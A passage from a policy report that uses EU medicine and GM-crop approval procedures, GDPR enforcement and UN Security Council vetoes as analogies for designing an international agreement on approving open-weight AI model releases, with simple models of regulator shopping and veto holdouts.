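At the third step, a concerned state can refuse only because of a "potential serious risk to public health", and it must explain its reasons in detail to the company and the other countries. It cannot refuse because it already has enough similar medicines or would have preferred a different trial, unless it can show that the difference creates such a risk. The European Commission's *Guideline on the definition of a potential serious risk to public health* (2006) treats refusals as exceptional. The official definition, which Ebbers and colleagues quote, requires a significant probability that a serious hazard from the medicine, in its proposed use, will affect public health. They write that what qualifies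 remains uncertain even with this guidance.

### An objection moves the decision to a joint body

An objection goes first to a coordination group with one representative per member state. The countries involved have 60 days to agree on what to do, and they must let the company present its case. EU lawmakers set up the group because experience with mutual recognition had shown that countries needed a formal way to cooperate and settle disagreements, according to recitals that Lexploria reproduces, apparently from the 2004 directive that amended the rules.

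If the group cannot agree, the case goes to the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, the expert committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). This counts as a referral in this report because it ends in a binding decision. The committee gives a reasoned opinion within 60 days, and the agency has 15 days to pass it on. The European Commission then has 15 days to draft a decision. Member states have 22 days to comment on the draft, and the Commission makes its final decision within 15 days after that. The countries concerned have 30 days to comply. The time limits for the whole process, from the objection to the compliance deadline, add up to 217 days. If the company asks the committee to re-examine its opinion, the case can take about four months longer.

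The Commission can depart from the committee's opinion if it explains why. In practice it mostly rubber-stamps the agency's opinions, according to *Improving Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Authority*.

An objecting country therefore has no veto. It can only move the decision from the reference state, which decides by default, to a joint body that may overrule either side. The Commission can order the objector to authorise the medicine or the reference state to revoke its earlier authorisation.

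Even after an objection, countries that agree with the reference state may authorise the medicine at the company's request before the Commission decides. They must later change or withdraw the authorisation if the Commission decides differently. In the 2007 wording, a country can also suspend a medicine on its own territory in an emergency until the EU decides, as long as it tells the Commission and the other states why by the next working day.

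### The reform speeds up recognition and adds a majority vote

The European Parliament approved a new medicines law on 25 November 2026. It enters into force on 23 December, but most of it applies from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). Until then, companies continue to follow the 2001 directive, according to *EU Pharma Package* (2026) by the law firm Arthur Cox.

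The changes appear in the compromise text that the Council of the EU circulated in February 2026. Mondaq's *EU Pharmaceutical Package* (2026) reports that the legal revision in September left the main elements intact, although it clarified some provisions. The ground of objection stays the same. The most important changes for recognition are these:

- The time limits get shorter. A decentralised procedure without an objection would take up to 210 days instead of 240. Mutual recognition would take 120 instead of 210, unless a concerned state asks for an updated report.
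- A country that the company left out can ask to join. It has 30 days after the application to do so, and it must give public health reasons connected with its patients' needs.
- If the coordination group cannot reach consensus, the majority's position goes to the Commission together with the dissenting views. The Commission may still consult the EMA's expert committee, but it no longer has to.

Lawmakers seem to have created the right to join so that medicines would reach countries that companies neglect. But a country that joins becomes a concerned state with the same right to object as the others, so a company could find it harder to avoid a sceptical regulator by not applying there.

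The majority vote brings the procedure closer to joint decision, but it would also remove an automatic second examination. Under the 2001 directive, a committee of experts examines every case the national regulators could not settle, whereas under the reform the Commission may have only those regulators' votes. Cases should finish sooner, but a mistake that most of the regulators share is less likely to be found.

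### Countries rarely object

Ebbers and colleagues studied 10,392 applications, about 1,300 a year. Only 377 (3.6%) led to a dispute in the coordination group. The group settled 272 of these by consensus, 239 in favour of the medicine and 33 against. The other 105, about 1% of all applications, went to the EMA's committee, which supported 68 and rejected 37. In total, 70 disputed applications were refused or withdrawn.

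The grounds varied a good deal:

| Ground of the objection | Disputes | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Several grounds of different kinds | 88 | 15 (17%) |
| Balance of benefits and risks | 83 | 8 (10%) |
| Design of the clinical studies | 64 | 21 (33%) |
| Equivalence to an existing medicine | 64 | 21 (33%) |
| Regulatory and procedural matters | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| Quality and manufacturing | 38 | 3 (8%) |

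All of these disputes officially concerned a potential serious risk to public health, but 30 were about the wording of the product information and 10 about administrative matters. Countries evidently use this ground for lesser objections too, and the directive has no step for rejecting trivial ones before they reach the group. The group and the committee did filter them, since only 2 of the 40 applications failed. Nineteen disputes were purely about safety, and every one of those medicines was authorised.

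Disputed applications fell from 86 in 2006 to 20 in 2013, or from 14.5% to 1.6% of applications. Ebbers and colleagues attribute this to learning, as companies prepared better applications or withdrew weak ones sooner, and regulators built up guidance and past cases. Part of the fall probably came from a shift to the decentralised procedure, which handled most applications from 2008 and produced disputes in 1.8% of cases, against 8.6% for mutual recognition. The study could not separate these effects because it had only totals for undisputed applications.

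Regulators also disagreed more often about products that other countries had not already examined in some form. Applications with a full dossier led to a dispute 10.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% for generics. This is a reason for caution about using the overall 3.6% rate as a guide to newer technology.

A low rate of disputes could mean that reference states make few mistakes, or that the concerned states do not look hard enough for them. The disputed procedures had a median of eight concerned states. If every procedure had eight, and they objected independently, a rate of 3.6% would mean that each country took a dispute to the coordination group in fewer than 1 in 200 of the cases it received. The countries also read the same company dossier and assessment report, so they can easily miss the same error. The figures do not measure how many bad approvals passed without an objection.

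Some applications fail before any dispute. Ebbers and colleagues surveyed companies about 208 applications and found that 11% had failed before reaching the coordination group. Only 16 of the 58 companies they asked replied, and the association of generic manufacturers declined to take part, although generics make up most of the procedure's work. The survey may still be roughly representative, since 4.8% of its applications led to a dispute, close to the 3.6% in the official data.

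### Five countries did most of the work

Companies can choose any member state as the reference state, but they use a few heavily. The Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, the United Kingdom (then a member) and Sweden were the reference state for 69% of the authorisations in the official index of these products and in just over three-quarters of the disputes.

This concentration could be a sign of laxity, if companies go where approval is easiest, or of capacity, if they go to agencies with the staff to handle many applications well. Lax approvals should fail more often once another country challenges them. The results for disputed applications are as follows:

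| Reference state | Disputes | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 81 | 4 (5%) |
| Germany | 68 | 9 (13%) |
| Denmark | 54 | 29 (54%) |
| United Kingdom | 51 | 6 (12%) |
| Sweden | 37 | 0 |
| All others | 86 | 22 (26%) |

Four of the five popular countries had fewer failures than the less popular ones, losing 19 of 237 disputes (8%) between them. This is more consistent with companies choosing these countries for their capacity than for their leniency. More than half of Denmark's disputed approvals failed, so on this evidence it is the one popular country that might have been too lenient.

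But other countries did challenge the popular five somewhat more often. If the five's share of the index is a fair measure of their share of applications, concerned states disputed their assessments about one and a half times as often as those of the rest. Their assessments could have been weaker, or companies could have taken more difficult products to experienced agencies. Ebbers and colleagues could not adjust for differences in the types of medicine each reference state handled. They recommend further research into the differences instead of explaining them.

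The available evidence rules out the idea that companies generally choose weak regulators, but some regulators may still compete for business by being lenient. To find out whether any do, I would need different data, such as how often regulators later withdrew or restricted medicines that each reference state had assessed.

### Why a developer might shop for a regulator

The unilateralist's curse arises from honest mistakes. Regulator shopping adds an incentive problem, because the developer picks the approver, the approver gains the business, and people elsewhere bear most of the harm.

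Suppose that a country gains *g* from an approval, in fees, jobs or investment, and that it experiences a share *s* of all the good and harm that the release does. Let *V* be the expected value of the release to everybody, which is negative if the harm outweighs the good. A country that considers only its own interests approves if

$$g + sV > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad V > -\frac{g}{s}$$

If the country gains €1 million and bears 2% of the harm, it will approve releases it expects to do up to €50 million of net harm. If it bears 20%, the limit falls to €5 million. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that small countries are the most tempted to approve harmful releases, because they bear a small share of the harm and can gain a lot from one new company.

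When one approval is enough, a single lenient regulator can let many more dangerous models through. If one of the five regulators in the earlier example approves 30% of dangerous models instead of 10%, the share that get through rises from 41% to 54%, and the developer will usually get approval sooner because it asks that regulator first. If three of the five must approve, the share rises only from 0.9% to 1.8%.

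Because other European countries can object to an approval, a company has a reason to choose a reference state whose assessments they trust. An approval that others will challenge is worth little to a company that plans to sell in ten countries, and a dispute can cause a delay of seven months or more. The popularity of the Netherlands and Sweden, whose approvals almost always survived a dispute, fits this explanation. The same pattern could arise if companies with strong products happened to prefer those agencies.

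Companies can still shop around, because they choose which countries may object as well as which one assesses. Disputed applications that failed involved a median of 5.5 concerned states, against 8 for those that succeeded. Ebbers and colleagues found this surprising, since more countries mean more chances for disagreement. They suggest that companies expect objections and apply only in selected countries. They also think a company using the decentralised procedure may withdraw when it meets objections and apply again with different claims or in different states. In their survey, companies had withdrawn 10% of applications in at least one country while going ahead elsewhere, mostly for reasons other than safety.

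### Data protection: a lead regulator and an outvoted one

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is another test of regulator shopping. Under its "one-stop shop" arrangement, a company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with a lead authority, which is the data protection authority of the country where it has its main establishment. Meta and several other large American companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads many of the most important cases.

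A drug company can pick a new reference state for each product, but a technology company would have to move its main establishment to change its lead authority. That makes shopping for a regulator slower, but it also means the host country could lose a headquarters and its jobs, rather than just the fees for one application.

The GDPR gives other authorities a limited right to object. The lead authority investigates and sends them a draft decision. They then have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection. If the lead authority does not accept the objection, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities sit together. The Board makes a binding decision by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it cannot do so in time.

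In the WhatsApp case, the other authorities' use of this right led to a much larger fine. The Irish regulator opened an inquiry in December 2018 into whether WhatsApp had told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Two years later it sent the other authorities a draft decision with a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight objected, and when the Irish regulator could not reach agreement with them, it referred the case to the Board in June 2021. On 28 July, in Binding Decision 1/2021, the Board ordered it to reassess and increase the fine. On 2 September the Irish regulator announced a fine of €225 million, between 4.5 and 7.5 times what it had proposed.

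Ireland may have been protecting a company that it wanted to keep, but the disagreement was partly about law. The Board decided that the fine should reflect the turnover of the whole Facebook group and all of the infringements found, and a regulator could have read the rules differently in good faith. A later case against Meta gives the suspicion more support. The Irish draft contained no fine for transferring Europeans' data to the United States, and the Board required one, which came to €1.2 billion in May 2023. Still, two disputed cases do not show how the Irish regulator behaved in undisputed cases, and a regulator that leads so many large cases will have many of the large disputes.

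The WhatsApp case shows the limits of a right to object more clearly. The other authorities could not object until Ireland had produced a draft, two years after it opened the inquiry, and they then corrected the size of a penalty for past conduct. A lenient enforcer can help a company by acting slowly, but a lenient licensing authority can help it by approving quickly, and an objection months later is much less useful against a quick approval.

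### What would carry over to published weights

By analogy, an AI agreement could copy several parts of the medicines procedure. Developers could send the same evidence to every member, a reference state could write the assessment, and the other members could have a fixed time to object on one defined ground. A joint body would settle disputes, and its decisions would bind every member.

European countries that approve a medicine may let the company start selling it while other countries dispute the approval, and a later decision can still remove it from pharmacies. The joint body could not undo the release of a model's weights, so an AI agreement would have to hold them back until the objection period and any referral had ended.

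That waiting period also determines whether a developer gains by seeking out a lenient regulator. A drug company needs other countries to recognize its approval before it can sell there. A developer of an open-weight model needs only one approval to reach every country, so without a waiting period it has no reason to choose a regulator that the others trust. With a waiting period, the developer gains little from choosing a lenient regulator except that a dispute starts sooner.

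Approval rules for open-weight models also could not let a developer choose the concerned states. Patients in France rarely take a medicine sold only in Spain and Portugal, but anyone in France can download a model released in Spain. Every member state would therefore need the right to object, and the reform's right to join a procedure is a small step in this direction.

The EU procedure's time limits are too long for open-weight models. A disputed medicine can take 13 to 14 months from the start of the procedure to the last national decision, even if the company does not ask for a re-examination. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber performance, so a model that waited more than a year could well be obsolete, and its developer would see the delay as a refusal. Members could shorten the limits, but regulators in a hurry would rely more on the reference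 state's report and be more likely to repeat its mistakes.

Medicines regulators also disagree much less than AI regulators might. If all five regulators in the earlier example tested every model and objected whenever their own result was bad, a safe model approved by the reference state would face an objection 59% of the time, or 87% with ten regulators. Most cases would then go to the joint body, so the agreement would amount to a joint decision with an extra first step. If three votes out of five settled every dispute, exactly the same models would be released as under a direct three-out-of-five vote.

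Members could avoid this by checking only some of each other's approvals, as European countries may in effect do. But suppose each of the four other regulators tests one approved model in four and detects 90% of the dangerous models it tests. A dangerous model approved by the reference state would then have a 36% chance of going unchallenged. Four regulators testing every model would almost never miss one if their errors were independent. The right to object therefore protects members only if they examine models thoroughly, and they would have to pay for those examinations even though the large majority would find nothing.

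The narrow ground for objection may be the hardest part to copy. European regulators had an official definition of a serious risk, and many were reviewing copies of medicines they already knew, yet they still raised disputes about wording as serious risks. Members of an AI agreement would start without a shared test for a dangerous model. They would also see fewer cases than the 1,300 a year that medicines regulators learned from, so they would probably take longer to agree on what counts as a good objection.

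## What happened when Europe used single consent for modified crops?

The EU also let one country approve genetically modified crops for all the others, but the arrangement broke down. Crops resemble published weights more closely than medicines do, because plants can reproduce after their release. In the preamble to *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), which still governs modified crops, EU lawmakers acknowledged that the organisms may reproduce and cross national frontiers, and that their effects on the environment may be irreversible.

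Crops are easier to withdraw than weights. European farmers mostly buy new maize seed every year, and maize has few wild relatives in Europe, so a government could remove a modified maize largely by stopping seed sales. The directive relies on such control. A first consent lasts at most ten years, the company must monitor the crop, and the authorities can change or end the consent if they learn of new risks. These measures would not work for weights that people have already downloaded.

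### One consent opens the market unless another state objects

A company applies to the authority of the country where it will first sell the crop. The procedure in the 2001 text then runs as follows:

1. The authority has 90 days to write an assessment report. If the report is favourable, the European Commission forwards it to the other member states within 30 days.
2. The other states and the Commission have 60 days to make "reasoned objections". They have until day 105 to settle them.
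3. If nobody objects, or the states settle their differences, the first authority issues its consent within 30 days, and the company can sell the crop throughout the EU.
4. If an objection stands, the Commission consults a scientific committee and drafts a decision, and representatives of the national governments vote on it. This can take 120 days, plus up to 90 days for the scientists and three months if the matter goes to ministers.

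The time limits add up to 210 days if no one objects, the same as for mutual recognition of a medicine. An objection extends them to about 18 months, not counting time spent waiting for the company to supply more data.

If the first authority refuses a crop, the company can still apply to another country's authority. It can also withdraw after an unfavourable report and apply elsewhere. This gave governments a reason to distrust each other's approvals.

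Once the EU had approved a crop, a member state could ban it on its own territory only provisionally, and only if new or reassessed scientific evidence gave the state detailed grounds for considering it a risk. An EU-level decision would then confirm or end the ban.

### Five governments held up every application

The trouble began under an older directive, from 1990, which also gave the first decision to one state. In June 1999, five of the fifteen member states (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) declared that they would try to suspend new authorisations until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing modified products. Together they could block decisions in the Council, where national ministers meet and larger countries had more votes. Decisions needed a qualified majority, which any 26 of the 87 votes could prevent, and the five governments had 30.

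Their votes should not have been enough to stop approvals, because the Commission was supposed to adopt any proposal that ministers neither adopted nor rejected in time. But the Commission held back. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the later trade ruling found that the five states, the Commission or both had prevented approvals by what they did or failed to do. The complaining countries had criticised the Commission's "wait-and-see" attitude, according to the news service Agence Europe.

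Some governments also banned products that the EU had already approved. USTR, the American government's trade office, lists Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg.

In May 2003 the United States and Canada took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Argentina followed a day later. The EU denied that any moratorium existed. The panel's report of September 2006, which the WTO (2006) summarised, found that:

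- the EU had applied a general moratorium in practice from June 1999 to August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel;
- it had caused undue delay for 24 of the 27 products at issue;
- none of the national bans at issue rested on an adequate risk assessment.

The complaining countries dated the start of the pause in approvals to October 1998, and most accounts say approvals resumed in 2004. The panel ruled on the delays and the missing assessments. It did not decide whether the crops were safe, so we cannot use its ruling to work out how many of the delayed products would have been false refusals.

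The ruling also came too late to help anyone who had been waiting. The panel was due to report in six months but took three years, partly because both sides asked for more time. In February 2008 the EU was still reporting "good progress" in talks with the three complainants, according to the WTO (2008).

Countries rarely objected to medicines under a similar procedure, whereas the moratorium on crops covered every pending application. Several differences could explain this. An objection to a crop only has to be "reasoned", a looser test than the one for medicines. The crops were also new and unpopular, unlike most of the medicines. Patients benefit directly from a medicine, but most European consumers saw little benefit in modified maize. Two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered most. Powerful open-weight models are probably closer to the crops in novelty and public disagreement.

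### Why the votes settled nothing

The committees in the earlier calculations always reach a result, because a model that does not get *k* yes votes is refused. Under the EU procedure for crops, governments need a qualified majority to approve a proposal and another to reject it, and abstentions count towards neither, so a vote can produce no result. Under the present rules, a qualified majority is at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the population.

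Suppose fifteen members have one vote each and either result needs ten votes. If each member independently votes yes or no with equal probability, 70% of ballots end without a decision. If each instead votes yes with probability 0.4, no with probability 0.4 and otherwise abstains, the share rises to 93%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how easily a divided membership produces no result. Voting again does not help much, since governments with fixed positions will vote the same way.

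The Commission then has to decide, and has done so readily for imported food and animal feed. In April 2015 it acknowledged that it had adopted its authorisations under the 2003 law on modified food and feed without a supporting opinion from the member states' committee, so a procedure meant to be the exception had become the norm.

Approval for cultivation was harder to get. The company Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell an insect-resistant maize called 1507 for planting. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed the maize, five supported it and four abstained. The 19 opponents fell short of a qualified majority, so the Commission had to decide. It had still not authorised the maize a year later.

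Another insect-resistant maize, Monsanto's MON 810, stayed on the market even though governments were divided over it too. The EU had authorised it in 1998, and Monsanto applied for renewal in April 2007. The law automatically extends an authorisation until the EU decides on its renewal, so farmers could still plant MON 810 in 2015, after eight years without a decision. 1507 stayed off the market because its default approval took effect only if the Commission issued it, and approval was unpopular.

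If an AI agreement relies on a default outcome, that outcome should therefore take effect automatically on a fixed date. Whether the default should be release or refusal is a separate choice.

### In 2015 states gained the right to refuse

The Commission proposed a way out of the deadlock, which became the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015). The EU would still assess the risks and authorise crops centrally, but each state could keep an authorised crop out of its own fields. A state can do this in two ways, as The Conversation explains:

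- While the EU is considering an application, a state can ask for its territory to be left out. It does not have to give reasons, but the company can object.
- After authorisation, a state can impose its own ban if it shows a compelling ground, such as land use, agricultural policy or social and economic effects.

The second route let governments give their real reasons for a ban without disputing the science. Under the 2001 directive, a government that disliked modified crops for political or economic reasons had to present its ban as a response to a scientific risk, and the WTO panel found that the bans failed that test. The grounds allowed since 2015 must differ from those in the EU's risk assessment, according to a summary by the European Parliament (2015).

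Transitional rules let states exclude themselves from existing authorisations and pending applications between 2 April and 3 October 2015. MON 810 was the only modified crop that European farmers were growing, and 19 of the 28 states asked to be left out. The list in NFU's *Two thirds of EU countries opt out of growing GMOs*, from the farmers' union for England and Wales, is as follows:

| Extent of the request | States |
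|---|---|
| Whole territory | Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, France, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia |
| Whole territory, except for research | Germany |
| Part of the territory | Belgium (Wallonia), United Kingdom (Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland) |

Companies seem to have put up little resistance. Germany asked to be left out of all pending cultivation applications, which were all for maize, and no applicant objected, according to *National prohibitions* by BVL, the German agency responsible for modified organisms.

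The opt-outs had no immediate effect on planting because farmers in the states that opted out were not growing modified maize. World Grain cites an October 2015 US Department of Agriculture report, which found that none of the five countries growing it (Spain, Portugal, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Romania) had asked to be left out.

Lawmakers also hoped that sceptical governments, once they could protect their own territory, would stop blocking crops that others wanted. The Conversation names Spain and England as places that might have benefited. The blocking does not appear to have stopped, since MON 810 still seems to be the only modified crop that EU farmers may plant. The opt-out ended much of the conflict over national bans, but it gave sceptical governments no reason to vote yes in Brussels.

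### New rules for gene-edited plants avoid the vote

On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted separate rules for plants made with newer methods such as gene editing, which can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from species it cannot be crossed with. The *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. It entered into force on 16 July and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission.

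Category 1 contains plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, as judged by limits on the size and number of their genetic changes. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide do not qualify, however small the change. Category 1 plants are exempt from the rules on modified crops, and so from the national opt-out. All other gene-edited plants fall into category 2, which keeps the existing authorisation procedure and the opt-out.

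Europe still uses single consent when a developer wants to run a field trial of a category 1 plant. One national authority checks the plant within 30 working days, and the other states and the Commission then have 20 days to object. They can object only because the plant does not meet the conditions for category 1. If any of them objects, the Commission consults the European Food Safety Authority and has 45 working days to prepare a decision. A developer that goes straight to the market applies to the Food Safety Authority instead, and the Commission decides.

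In both cases the member states' committee can vote by simple majority, but it only advises the Commission, so a split vote cannot stop a decision. The EU has removed both the political vote and the opt-out for the plants it considers least risky, and kept them for the rest. Developers cannot use the procedure until 2028, so nobody knows yet whether governments will accept it. Governments could still continue the old dispute under the new procedure by arguing over which category a plant belongs to.

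### Which of these steps could an AI agreement avoid?

In the crops case, governments distrusted the approving authority, routinely objected, deadlocked when they voted and eventually won the right to opt out. By analogy, members of an AI agreement could design rules to avoid the first three steps to some extent, but the right to opt out is the hardest step to copy.

Members could reduce distrust by not letting the developer choose its assessor or try again elsewhere after a refusal. They could assign each model to an assessor by lot and send every assessment, including unfavourable ones, to all the other members. They could also borrow the directive's "step by step" principle, under which a developer tests a crop under containment and then in field trials before selling it. An AI developer could similarly offer a model as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights. This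 would show how people misuse the model through the developer's interface, but much less about what they could do after retraining it.

These measures address only distrust of the assessor. Austria would probably have opposed modified maize whoever had examined it. Better tests bring members closer to agreement if they share a goal, as in the earlier calculations, but more testing may change few votes when governments want different things, as they did over crops.

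Members could limit routine objections by agreeing to object only on a narrow, measurable ground, as the EU has done for category 1 plants. The closest equivalent for AI would be a fast route for models no more capable than those already public, since publishing another one adds little harm. Members could exclude models with certain abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, just as the EU excludes herbicide-tolerant plants from category 1. But measuring what a model can do is much harder than counting changes in a plant's DNA, because the results depend on how hard the testers try.

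Deadlock is the easiest step to avoid, because a single voting threshold with an automatic default always produces a decision, although the outvoted members may not accept it.

The opt-out worked for crops because a government can control what grows on its own soil. Fields are visible, and farmers buy their seed from registered suppliers. According to EU Monitor, a state that grows modified crops must also take measures near its borders to keep them out of neighbouring countries that ban them. But EU lawmakers conceded in the preamble to the 2026 regulation that the law on modified organisms is hard to enforce on some gene-edited plants, because laboratories cannot distinguish them from conventional ones. Model weights are even harder to police, because inspectors would first have to find the private computers that store them.

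Even a well-enforced ban on downloads would give little protection against misuse from abroad. Suppose a country's ban stops 80% of a model's use at home, but 90% of the harm to the country comes from users abroad. The ban then removes only 8% of the harm, and the country loses most of the model's benefits. These figures are invented, and a ban would work better for a country mainly worried about misuse by its own citizens.

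A national opt-out could still be useful for objections about lawful use at home. A government worried about jobs, copyright or the quality of public services could bar its agencies and registered companies from using a model, and could probably enforce most of the ban. These worries are closer to the grounds the EU accepted in 2015 than to a fear of cyberattacks or biological weapons. For dangers that cross borders, a member that lost the vote could only accept the release or leave the agreement, and leaving would not keep the model out either.

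## What does a veto let its holder do?

European governments that lost the vote on modified maize could at least keep it out of their own fields, but no government could do the same with published weights. A veto would let a member that feared a model block it before release. The error rates calculated earlier for an any-member veto hold only if members use it solely to judge the model. But when others want a release, a member can also use its veto to win concessions unrelated to safety.

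### Three reasons to refuse

A member can block a release for very different reasons. They are easiest to tell apart by asking what would change its vote:

- In an honest safety refusal, the member believes that the model is dangerous. Better evidence or a safer version of the model would change its vote.
- In a holdout, the member does not mind the release but wants a larger share of the gains from it, such as a local data centre or early access to the developer's next model. A better offer would change its vote.
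- In hostage-taking, the member wants a concession on an unrelated matter, such as a tariff. Nothing the developer did to the model would change its vote.

Governments often have several motives at once, and one that blocks a release to get a better deal or a concession on another issue can always claim to be worried about safety. Other members may learn the real reason only from what it asks for in private.

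### If every member charges for its consent

In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, Michael Heller (1998) described the general problem behind holdouts. He wanted to explain why many Moscow shops stood empty in the early 1990s while traders sold plenty of goods from kiosks outside. Several public bodies held rights over each shop, and any of them could prevent its use. James Buchanan and Yong Yoon (2000) gave the problem a simple mathematical form in *Symmetric Tragedies*.

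Their model carries over to releases as follows. Suppose that the value of a release to its developer is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each of *n* members charges a fee for its consent. If the fees add up to *P*, the developer goes ahead only when the release is worth more than *P* to it, so the share of releases that go ahead is

$$Q = 1 - P$$

A member that charges *p* while the others together charge *R* earns *p*(1 − *R* − *p*) on average. This is largest when *p* = (1 − *R*)/2. If all members charge the same fee, *R* is (*n* − 1)*p*, which gives

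$$p = \frac{1}{n+1}, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

| Members that can refuse | Fee each one charges | Releases that go ahead | Members' combined income per proposed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 1/11 | 0.08 |

With no fees, every release would go ahead. Separate fees also earn the members less than a joint fee would. Five members that charge separately earn 0.14 in total, but if they let one body charge a single fee of 1/2, they would earn 0.25 and three times as many releases would go ahead. When members charge separately, each ignores that raising its own fee drives away developers who would also have paid the others.

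The model probably overstates the damage in one way, because members would also benefit from many releases and so have a reason to charge less. If each of five members gained 0.2 from every release, a third of releases would go ahead instead of a sixth. That is still far too few, since each member counts only its own benefit. The members might also negotiate together, which the model rules out.

In another respect, the model understates the harm a veto can do. A developer that gives its weights away earns only a small part of the value they create, so a fee that is small compared with the public benefit could stop the release. Some members might also ask for something worse than money, such as an AI model that gives their government's preferred answers on political questions.

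A member can hold out for a fee only if the developer needs its vote. If four votes out of five are enough, the developer can leave out whichever member charges most, and members competing to be included will bid their fees down to nothing. Two members could still hold out together, but they would have to coordinate. Lowering the requirement from five votes to four therefore removes most of the members' bargaining power and also lets through many more safe models.

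### Vetoes in the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council has the longest record of vetoes on matters of international security. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires nine of the Council's fifteen votes for any substantive decision, including the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members. In practice the Council does not let an abstention block a decision, so a permanent member can veto a proposal only by voting against it.

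By 7 April 2026, the permanent members of the UN Security Council had cast 320 vetoes against 265 proposals, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). Vetoes outnumber proposals because more than one member can veto the same proposal.

| Permanent member | All vetoes | Since 1990 | On applications for UN membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 156 | 42 | 51 |
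| United States | 94 | 27 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 | 2 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |

China and Russia together vetoed another proposal on 17 September, and Russia vetoed one alone on 30 October, so the total is now at least 323. These figures understate the veto's effect because governments often don't propose texts they expect a permanent member to block.

Governments cast many of these vetoes because they objected to what the proposal would do. The United States has mostly used its veto to stop texts that it thought would harm Israel, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). But three episodes show other uses of a veto.

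The dispute over new UN members ended in a trade. The Charter makes membership depend on the applicant's merits, but the Soviet Union vetoed countries that the West supported, and the Western majority withheld its votes from Soviet allies. In 1948 the International Court of Justice advised that a member may not make its consent to one applicant depend on the admission of others. Governments kept imposing such conditions, and no country joined for more than five years after Indonesia did in September 1950. In December 1955 the Security Council voted on 18 applicants as a package. The government in Taiwan, which then held China's seat, vetoed Mongolia, and the Soviet Union vetoed the Western-backed applicants in return. The next day the Soviet Union proposed leaving out Mongolia and Japan, and the UN admitted the other 16.

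A release veto could produce the same kind of trade. If Washington and Beijing each blocked the other's models, they might eventually agree to approve a batch from both sides, including models that one of them had refused out of real concern about safety. A rule meant to keep dangerous models out would then let them through, because each member had learned to bargain with its refusals.

China appears to have used its veto to punish a government over Taiwan. Macedonia recognised Taiwan in January 1999, and on 25 February China vetoed an extension of the UN's preventive peacekeeping mission there. China's ambassador said that the situation had stabilised and that the UN needed its resources elsewhere, but most observers inferred that the veto was about Taiwan. The timing is strong evidence for this, and two years earlier China had vetoed a mission to Guatemala, which also had ties to Taiwan.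 China let the Guatemalan mission go ahead within weeks, after private talks. The mission in Macedonia ended, and a month later war in neighbouring Kosovo sent hundreds of thousands of refugees across the border.

In March 2024 Russia vetoed an extension of the panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. The panel had been reporting on evidence that North Korea was shipping weapons to Russia. Russia argued that the sanctions were outdated and should have an end date, but it also had an obvious interest in getting rid of the investigators. An AI agreement would face a similar risk if members could veto the budget or mandate of the body that tests their models.

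### Public debate has not stopped the vetoes

After Russia invaded Ukraine and vetoed a Security Council draft resolution on the invasion, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 76/262 in April 2022. It requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with the same situation. The Assembly also invites the Council to send a report at least 72 hours before the meeting. The vetoing member gets priority on the speakers' list. It does not have to explain its veto, but Security Council Report found that every vetoing member has chosen to speak.

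The Assembly had held 13 such debates by the end of 2025 and has held more this year. Europa Press' *Rusia defiende su veto a la resolución de EEUU sobre el Sáhara* (2026) reports that Russia used one on 10 November to defend its October veto, arguing that the American text ignored the people of Western Sahara. The Assembly cannot overturn a veto, and vetoes have not become rarer. Permanent members blocked seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986, though nobody can tell whether they would have blocked even more without the debates.

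In July 2022, Russia vetoed a renewal of cross-border aid to Syria, and the Security Council then agreed on a new text. Denmark said that public pressure from the ten elected members, who held a united position, may have helped.

An AI agreement could go further and require members to publish the evidence behind a refusal. This would make hostage-taking more awkward, but a government could usually find some test result to cite. China gave a respectable reason for its 1999 veto, and having to repeat it in the Assembly would probably not have changed its vote.

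To limit conflicts of interest, Article 27(3) also requires a Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain on certain decisions about settling it peacefully. Security Council Report cites eight cases in which members complied between 1946 and 1951, and 16 in which they did not between 1952 and 1990. Since 1960, members have hardly ever abstained on this ground. An AI agreement could similarly bar members from vetoing models that compete with those of their own companies. The United States and China would then have to abstain on most important releases, so they would have a strong reason to let the rule lapse, as Council members did.

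### A veto protects the default outcome

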